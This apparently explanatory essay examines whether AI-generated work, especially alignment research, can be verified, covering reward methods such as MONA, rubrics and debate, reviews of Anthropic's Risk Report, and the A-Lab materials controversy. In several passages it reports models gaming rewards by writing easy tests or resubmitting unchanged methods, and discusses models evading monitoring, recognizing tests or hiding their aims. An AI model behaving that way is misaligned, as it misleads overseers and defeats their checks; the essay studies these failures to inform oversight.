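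Drug developers can also proceed in steps, from cells to animals, then to a few volunteers on low doses, and then to larger trials. A failure along the way may be tragic, but it harms a limited number of people and the researchers can learn from it. Nobody could deploy a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and then correct it after the catastrophe. As a safer option, AI developers could reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but that proxy is the most likely to produce errors that evaluators miss.

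The argument depends on whether alignment researchers have anything like the animal studies and small trials. Experiments on today's models are safe, and they would be good evidence about the next model if it differed only a little. One reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Small steps are better than large ones, but they help less if a system behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with something worse, because its earlier record would then show no problems.

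### Is checking work easier than doing it?

People often delegate work they can't do themselves. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) suggests that many of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, stem from how well this works. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and therefore expects people to succeed in delegating alignment research to AI.

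Wentworth thinks verification is usually hard, and uses the contents of his house as evidence. If he picked an object at random, such as a chair or water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find faults he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix faults their customers can't see. He and Christiano had already argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow some of the room's air outside, which draws warm outdoor air in elsewhere, but a buyer who feels cold air from the vent may never think about that.

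A reader objected that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features he had overlooked. He added that buyers with little time only need something that improves their lives, not the best product possible. This is a fair reply about water bottles, where an unnoticed fault does little harm, but it is less reassuring when one hidden fault can ruin the whole project. In Wentworth's example, 100 workers build a product, and each has to get one part right. If it fails at launch, a worker may still be unable to tell whether their own part was to blame.

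A mathematical example also supports Wentworth. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Anyone can write a program that finishes, such as one that prints a word and stops, but checking whether someone else's program finishes can be impossible.

Christiano's side replies that an overseer doesn't have to accept every piece of work. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that finishes, and a programmer delivers one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The overseer can ask for a clearer program. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. In software testing terms, this makes the check sound but incomplete,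 since the overseer rejects some good work along with the bad.

That works well if the difficult cases look difficult. Wentworth's side answers that an adversary would look for a difficult case that seems clear to the overseer. An attacker needs only one good place to hide a flaw in a large program, so the defender has to search all of it.

Christiano's side accepts that hidden flaws are hard to find but points out that they are usually easy to confirm once found. If an AI reviewer flags an input as making a program leak passwords, anyone can try that input. People could therefore have AI systems search each other's work for flaws and could themselves check only the reported ones.

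Overseers can prove that a program has a security flaw with a single example, but no number of harmless examples proves that it has none, because that is a claim about all inputs. A reviewer who finds no flaw may have missed one. The judgment that an AI system is safe is also a claim about all inputs, so examples can't prove it either.

Mathematicians require anyone who makes a claim about infinitely many cases to prove it. An overseer could likewise reject any program that came without a proof that it was secure. But somebody would still have to define "secure" exactly, and Wentworth thinks that doing this for outsourced code can take as much work as writing the code. Nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough for a proof checker to verify that an AI system operating in the world is safe.

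Neither side has shown that checking is easy or hard in general, and the question may be too broad to have an answer. An overseer who can recognize clear work and is able to reject everything else can delegate a great deal. Rejecting unclear work helps less if every design for a powerful AI system is too complicated for anyone to judge. Even Wentworth, who gives Christiano almost no chance of being right about verification, thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

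### How much of the work is ordinary science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more hopeful account in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they use a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, what the results mean and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but people have a strong record of answering them because they can run more experiments and, in some fields, check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mainly think and argue, and their disagreements can last for centuries.

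Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. If a researcher claims to have found the part of a model that makes it flatter users, for example, a colleague can switch that part off and see whether the flattery stops. The claim still requires interpretation, but other people can test its predictions. Research on making AI more capable also requires taste and interpretation, so it differs less from alignment research than it may seem to. Companies have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating difficult work, though Carlsmith warns that the improvements might come too late for alignment.

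Carlsmith also sets a lower standard than people often have in mind. The first goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so overseers have to judge expert work rather than the work of a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks human researchers could solve the problem alone must already believe that people can recognize a good solution. But Carlsmith points out a weakness in this argument, which is that people usually know a human colleague is trying to do good research and may not know this about an AI system.

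On Carlsmith's plan, developers would automate the empirical work first. They could then have a very large number of AI researchers test oversight methods and study what goes on inside models, and use the results to evaluate conceptual work. This order seems sensible, and it answers the claim that nothing in alignment can be checked, but Bowkis and colleagues don't make that claim. They argue mostly about the final judgment, and Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is at least partly conceptual because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He is "cautiously optimistic" that automating expert-level alignment research won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that good experiments will lead people to the right overall conclusion.

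### A safety assessment with no outcome to check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a real example of such a judgment. Anthropic considered whether its AI models might use their access to an organization's systems in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers, and concluded that the risk was low.

The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test them. Several of the other claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic had not observed severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if its monitoring would have detected it. If the first claim is wrong, the claims that depend on it become weaker together, like the tests in the calculation above. Anthropic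 listed the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the limitations of its argument, and acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring also looked weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

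Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

Later events are unlikely to settle who judged the evidence best. Suppose one analyst puts the probability of a catastrophe in the next year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the first is right and 90% likely if the second is, so it favors the first analyst by only 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the second by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to use the answer to prevent it.

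More access doesn't necessarily make the judgment easy either. In November, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on extensive private data. METR's evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D had been low in July, but the two disagreed about whether a warning was due, since METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

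### The premises that remain unproved

The METR reviews show that experts find it hard to combine evidence about safety, but not that AI systems would do it worse. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect errors in AI-generated alignment research to be harder to find than errors in human research, but they report no experiment that compares the two. Some differences between AI and human researchers might help reviewers. For example, reviewers can run the same AI agent hundreds of times with small changes to its instructions and see whether its conclusions change, which is hardly practical with a human scientist.

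No one has shown that the first serious error would be beyond repair, either. Developers could learn from failure, as other engineers do, if a misaligned system caused a smaller disaster first or if they noticed the problem while they could still shut the system down. The argument is strongest for systems that could both hide their aims and prevent people from correcting them. The limited capabilities that reassured Jurkovic and colleagues would no longer protect people from such systems.

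Researchers could test some of the other premises now. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use AI to hide errors in research papers while another team, also with AI assistance, tries to find them. They also suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, to see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. In another experiment, non-experts would judge work that experts can mark reliably. Researchers could use the same tests on the two main remedies under discussion: training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill transfers, and breaking hard judgments into easier ones.

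All these experiments need problems with known answers. If reviewers caught nearly every planted error, that would be good evidence against the claim that AI research is unusually hard to check. But the experiments would only test errors that people already knew about or knew where to look for, and reviewers might do worse on errors nobody had thought of.

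## Whether substitutes for a check can be built

People who hold the third view accept that much important work has no ready-made check, but think overseers can still build a reward signal for it. An overseer might judge each step of the work, mark the result against a list of criteria, or listen to two AI systems argue about it. Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research depends on improving such methods.

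To tell whether a substitute works, researchers need something to compare it with. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, said that a good test needs real-world tasks that people can't judge reliably on their own but that have known answers. Few tasks meet all three conditions, so Leike recommended planting errors. Researchers take a real question and an AI system's answer, and have a person or another AI system put a subtle flaw in the answer. They then show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and give some evaluators help, such as a critique written by a language model. The help is useful if the evaluators who receive it find the flaw more often.

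Leike reported that critiques of this kind helped people find flaws in summaries. An audience member objected that an assistant might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of mistakes. Leike agreed that these signs could be hard to remove.

### Judging each step

In process supervision, people mark each line of many worked solutions as right or wrong, and developers train a second model to predict the marks. That model then scores new solutions. If it gives the three steps of a solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 of being right, the whole solution scores

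0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58

and the low third number shows where the trouble probably is.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding each step of reasoning with rewarding only the final answer on school mathematics problems. The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but when only the final answer was rewarded, more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers did, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 ratings of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A model trained on these ratings, used to select one of 1,860 attempts at each problem, picked a right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

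These are good results, but a person can usually tell whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried step-by-step rewards for its R1 model and abandoned them. It found that in general reasoning it was hard to define a step and to judge whether a given step was right, and that the model learned to exploit the scorer.

### Rewarding a forecast

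The value of a step in a long project depends on what comes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with this by crediting each step with the rewards that follow it:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. A model can therefore learn a long plan that nobody understands, provided that the plan ends in a high score.

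*MONA* (2025), whose title is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes replacing the later rewards with a forecast. Each step earns

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the work. The overseer looks ahead, but training never passes a later reward back to an earlier step. The model has no reason to prepare an opaque strategy, because the preparation earns nothing unless the overseer can see its point.

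In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the final reward depends on whether the program passes the model's own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were very easy to pass. With MONA, the model gained nothing by writing easy tests, because the overseer scored the tests before the model wrote the program.

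Some invented numbers show both the benefit and the cost. Suppose the model can begin in three ways:

| Tests the model writes | Chance that the program passes them | Overseer's forecast | Chance that the program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, thorough tests | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Tests that almost any program passes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| An unfamiliar but excellent kind of test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

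Ordinary reinforcement learning favors tests that almost any program passes, while MONA favors thorough ones and more than doubles the chance of a correct program. But neither method finds the excellent tests, because the overseer doesn't see their value. In 2016, some expert commentators thought a move by the Go program AlphaGo was a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best of the match. A system that needed their approval for every move would probably not have learned to play it.

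The overseer can recover part of this loss by trying the unfamiliar tests and raising the forecast if they work. But an overseer who raises forecasts whenever the final score goes up will soon reward the trivial tests too. MONA also leaves the model free to mislead the overseer within a single step. Its designers accept this because they think such tricks are easier to deal with than tricks spread over many steps.

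For research, the method relies on an overseer who can predict which experiments are worth doing, and that judgment can't be checked quickly either.

### Marking against written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. A person or a model decides which criteria a piece of work meets, and the reward is

(*w*₁*m*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

where *w* is the number of points for a criterion and *m* is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. Suppose that a rubric for advice about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 3 for using plain words. An answer that does everything except ask about duration gets 13 / 18, or about 0.72. It still gets 0.72 if it also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, unless somebody thought to write a criterion about doses.

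Much of the evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote rubrics to mark AI answers in 5,000 medical conversations. A language model using these rubrics agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In the same year Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on rubric scores, and it did up to roughly 30% better on HealthBench than a model trained on a single overall rating. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, the result shows mainly that training on rubrics improves rubric scores.

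Experts may agree on whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric but disagree about whether those criteria describe good work. This matters more for research than for first aid. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had pairs of AI safety researchers discuss proposals they had scored differently, and sorted the reasons for their disagreements. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A rubric has to fix those weights in advance, so using one would impose a single weighting on researchers who disagree about it.

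A model may also ignore a criterion. The researchers' rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models given the same rubric did so anyway. Baig and colleagues found that this consideration drove 42% of the models' written justifications when both proposals answered the same question. Most models still did better with the rubric than without it.

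Without criteria or outside evidence, a model's opinion can be worth very little. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. Modern models are far better at chemistry, but developers still often rely on weak checks. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, nine of which could run the whole cycle of experiments by themselves. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside that cycle, and it predates language models.

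### Debate and smaller questions

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each points out errors in the other's case, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Proponents hope that lying is harder than telling the truth when a capable opponent is looking for errors. One member of Leike's audience had learned to do something similar with physicists, by getting two of them to argue about quantum gravity.

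In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some hard evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a wider set of tests the same year, with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone.

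*TASTE* has some evidence on whether discussion improves research judgments, although its researchers were trying to agree rather than win. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences among the proposals matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 53% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time across all judgments. Only judgments held with strong confidence seemed to improve, from 59% to 68%, but with 65 comparisons after discussion, chance could explain that difference.

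The reasons for the disagreements may explain why talking helped so little. About 37% came from misreading, confusing text, an ambiguous question or ignorance of earlier work, which a conversation can often fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts nobody had established, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and discussion alone may not settle those.

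An overseer can also split a hard question into parts that are easier to check. Leike described a series of assistants, the first trained on tasks people can judge alone, such as deciding whether a reported bug in a program is real. People then use that assistant to judge tasks at a second level, such as deciding whether a whole program is sound. An assistant trained on those tasks helps people judge the next level. Leike thinks alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, and hopes that even the second level would let people evaluate all the research whose flaws they could confirm once somebody pointed them out.

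Errors in judging the parts of a task can accumulate, however. If an overseer judges each of 50 parts correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 50 correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Leike thought that knowing when to trust the assistant was a more serious problem. A system might learn to recognize tasks that are too hard for people to supervise and disregard people's instructions on those.

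A dishonest debater can also exploit the splitting by offering an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it in a reasonable time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. They assume in their proof that small errors in the answers to the parts of a question don't change the main answer too much. A safety assessment may not meet this condition, because one mistaken assumption can reverse its conclusion.

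### Skills that carry over

Overseers would need fewer substitutes if the skills a model learns on mathematics and code carried over to other tasks. A model that learns to look for gaps in a proof might also look for them in an argument about economic policy.

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them, so the training method matters as much as the subject. But most of the other tasks also had answers that a program could check, so the result is only indirect evidence about tasks without such a check.

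*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports that training on checkable problems has limited benefits for open-ended work such as outlining an essay or planning meals, and instead uses a model of human preferences as the reward. Mertens and colleagues found that models made broad gains on ordinary work tasks, which suggests the benefits may be wider. But developers trained those models in many ways at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from training on mathematics and code.

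People also disagree about what to expect for research. A commenter on *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* argues that even ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment, so feedback from experiments and proofs will produce a good AI scientist only if it also happens to improve that judgment. The commenter adds that companies will have a commercial reason to work on the problem. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators was unsure whether good taste in checkable research would transfer to uncheckable research, and reasoned that models would probably be much stronger already if improving on one hard-to-verify benchmark easily improved results on the rest.

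Another kind of transfer is from a weak supervisor to a strong student. Researchers have a weak model label examples, with some mistakes, and train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the strong model will learn the task and not the mistakes, as a good student may outgrow a mediocre teacher. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and *c* is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

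Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for better ways of doing this, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97, close to complete success, on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents used the PGR to decide which methods to keep, and calculating it requires correct labels. Nobody would have those labels for a task that only the strong model can do, so people would have to trust that a method chosen on other tasks still worked.

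### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

AI agents can also do alignment research well when people supply the measurements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then improve the method or borrow from the other agents.

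The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result the method had closed. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, it would score

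(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.57. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. This rewards agents for fixing the underlying behavior, because a trick that works on only one benchmark is worthless.

The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also tested the results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, in multi-turn conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

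The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal), and also improved the model on the unseen benchmark. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over. This suggests that people building substitutes for a check can get real improvements by using several imperfect measures instead of relying on one.

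Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their ideas after seeing the scores and the people could not. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its margin is bound to be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people build the benchmarks and agents search for promising methods. In a fairer test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

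The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. None of the methods the researchers reported was among the 39. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes messier runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Each run left a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes misunderstood the purpose of a task even as their scores rose.

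Chen and colleagues also tested the method by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training examples for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. An AI system from another audit measured both results, so they are evidence about behavior in that audit, not about alignment as a whole.

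An earlier version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, called the benchmarks objective. The revised version calls them "pre-specified" and drops "Reliably" from the title. Both changes are right. People choose what a benchmark measures, and language models grade some of the answers. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways the approach could go wrong.

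### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* tests a judgment for which no such measurements exist. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Models must pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

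Even that 60% could be luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time.

The gap between models and people may be wider than the scores suggest, because the labels themselves contain errors. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is truly better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

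*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which equals 0.77 if *q* is about 0.87. On the same assumptions, a model that matches the labels 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

Part of the models' trouble seems fixable. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, which is much worse than guessing. On those 18 pairs, models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, and hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points. Readers also objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One of *TASTE*'s creators agreed it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

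Baig and colleagues found that the other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. Many of these models are very good at mathematics and programming, so their scores are evidence against the idea that skill at checkable work automatically brings this kind of judgment. But 92 pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

A different measure of research taste gives nearly the opposite result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the programming so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach the best human expert's score on each problem. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's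 runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs.

The two benchmarks differ in more than whether they include a check. In *TasteVal*, a model sees the result of one experiment before it designs the next, and can recover from a poor choice. In *TASTE*, it has to judge a whole project from a page of text, as a funder or research manager often does. The pattern is still what one would expect if models had learned to respond to results but not to predict which questions are worth asking.

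Another possible explanation is that the experts were wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so a model that correctly predicted a disappointing result would lose a point if the experts had liked the idea. Researchers could test this by running the projects in a few dozen of the pairs and comparing the results with the experts' and the models' choices. That would take months and cover only projects whose value shows up soon after they end.

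## Whether a physical result settles that the work was right

When experts disagree about whether an idea is good, somebody can try it and measure what happens, and the result doesn't depend on who argued best. In some laboratories, this is an excellent way to judge an AI system's work. But a measurement usually supports a fairly narrow claim, such as that a powder deflects X-rays at certain angles, and people often rely on it for a broader one, such as that they have made a new material.

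### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure samples, and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next experiment. *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes an early project of one such laboratory, Ada. The team wanted recipes that would raise the hole mobility of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic material common in a newer type of solar cell. Hole mobility is how easily positive charges move through a material.

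A proper measurement of hole mobility requires a device with several layers, which takes too long to build for every sample. The team used a substitute that they called pseudomobility:

pseudomobility = conductance of the film / light absorbed by its charged molecules

A film conducts better if it contains more charges or if the charges move more easily. The amount of light the charged molecules absorb indicates how many charges there are, so dividing the film's conductivity by that amount should give a number proportional to how easily the charges move (their mobility).

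The loop was much like the later one for palladium. Ada made and photographed each film and measured its conductance and light absorption at seven points, and the algorithm chose the next mixture and heating time. Two separate campaigns of 35 samples each ended at the same recipe, with about 0.4 molecules of a cobalt additive per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and about 75 seconds of heating.

This agreement is good evidence that Ada had found the highest pseudomobility in the range it searched. It is much weaker evidence about mobility itself, because both campaigns used the same formula, and nobody had yet put the films into solar cells.

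Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, came closer to what they wanted, which was a better phase-change material. Such a material can store information by switching between a disordered and a crystalline state. The two states are easier to tell apart with light if their optical band gaps (roughly, the energies at which they begin to absorb light) are far apart, so the team looked for the largest difference in band gap.

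Researchers prepared a wafer with 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium. In each cycle, an algorithm called CAMEO chose a spot and directed an intense X-ray beam at it to measure the crystal structure, while a human expert worked out the band-gap difference from optical measurements of the same spot. CAMEO first mapped which structures occurred where. It then searched for the mixture with the largest band-gap difference, using the boundaries between structures to guide the search because unusual properties often appear there. After 19 cycles and about ten hours, it found a mixture with a difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for GST225, a well-known mixture of the same elements. Measuring all 177 spots takes more than 90 hours.

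Kusne and colleagues later analyzed the whole wafer, so they could confirm that CAMEO hadn't overlooked a better spot. They also ran the algorithm 100 times on the stored data, where on average it was up to about 20 cycles ahead of both random choice and a standard search method. They then built memory devices from the new material. The devices survived at least 30,000 switching cycles and had up to 50% more distinguishable levels than devices made from GST225.

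The check on CAMEO's result is about as convincing as a physical check gets. The team measured the property it cared about, compared the winner with every alternative on the wafer, and tried it in a working device. As mentioned earlier, Ding and colleagues singled out CAMEO for its externally validated check.

### The A-Lab's new compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes compounds by mixing and heating powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The researchers had given it 58 targets that simulations predicted to be stable or nearly so. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported making 52 of these. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and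 temperatures, and if those recipes failed, another algorithm proposed different ones. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% appeared to produce their target.

One target was a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes formed two compounds that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm switched to ingredients that formed a more reactive compound along the way, and by the A-Lab's estimate the target then made up 75% of the product.

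The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to find out what each powder contained. The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern that deflects X-rays at particular angles, so the instrument records a series of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the spacing between the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks appear together.

Software interpreted the peaks. The team had no measured patterns for most of its targets, so it calculated patterns from simulated structures. One set of models suggested which compounds a powder contained. Another program then estimated how much of each compound was present using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts details such as the atomic spacing until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

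Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected version of the article, explain that they trained the refinement program by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for reducing a standard measure of misfit:

*R* = √[ Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ² ]

where *y*ᵢ is the measured intensity at angle *i*, *c*ᵢ is the calculated intensity, and *w*ᵢ gives more weight to more precise readings. A low *R* means that the two patterns look alike. It does not establish that the powder contains the compounds in the calculation, because a different set of compounds might fit equally well. The training data consisted of only eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound.

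An error at this stage could also stop the work too soon, because the A-Lab would not try another recipe if the software misidentified some other powder as the target.

### The critique and the correction

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon posted on social media that the article had "very serious problems" (Chemistry World, 2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then worked with colleagues on a full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that people had helped to make after the 17 days. They treated 36 as full successes by the A-Lab's own standard and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

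| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound was identified correctly, but somebody had already reported it | 3 |

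The calcium iron phosphate was the exception. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials were new at the time of publication.

The most common problem is clearest in the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people had helped to make. In the predicted compound, the magnesium and nickel atoms have separate positions. But chemists had long known mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which the two metals share the same positions at random. An ordered crystal would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21°, and these were missing.

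The size of the crystal's repeating unit also matched a random mixture. Its edge measures 4.2140 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and in a mixture the length changes roughly in proportion to the amount of each. The sample's measured 4.2031, which implies that the share of magnesium oxide was

(4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74

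This is very close to the three quarters in the recipe. The synthesis had gone well, but it produced a material chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the atoms were ordered. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally and produce nearly the same pattern either way. One oxide of lead, tin and antimony that the A-Lab reported as new appears to be a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

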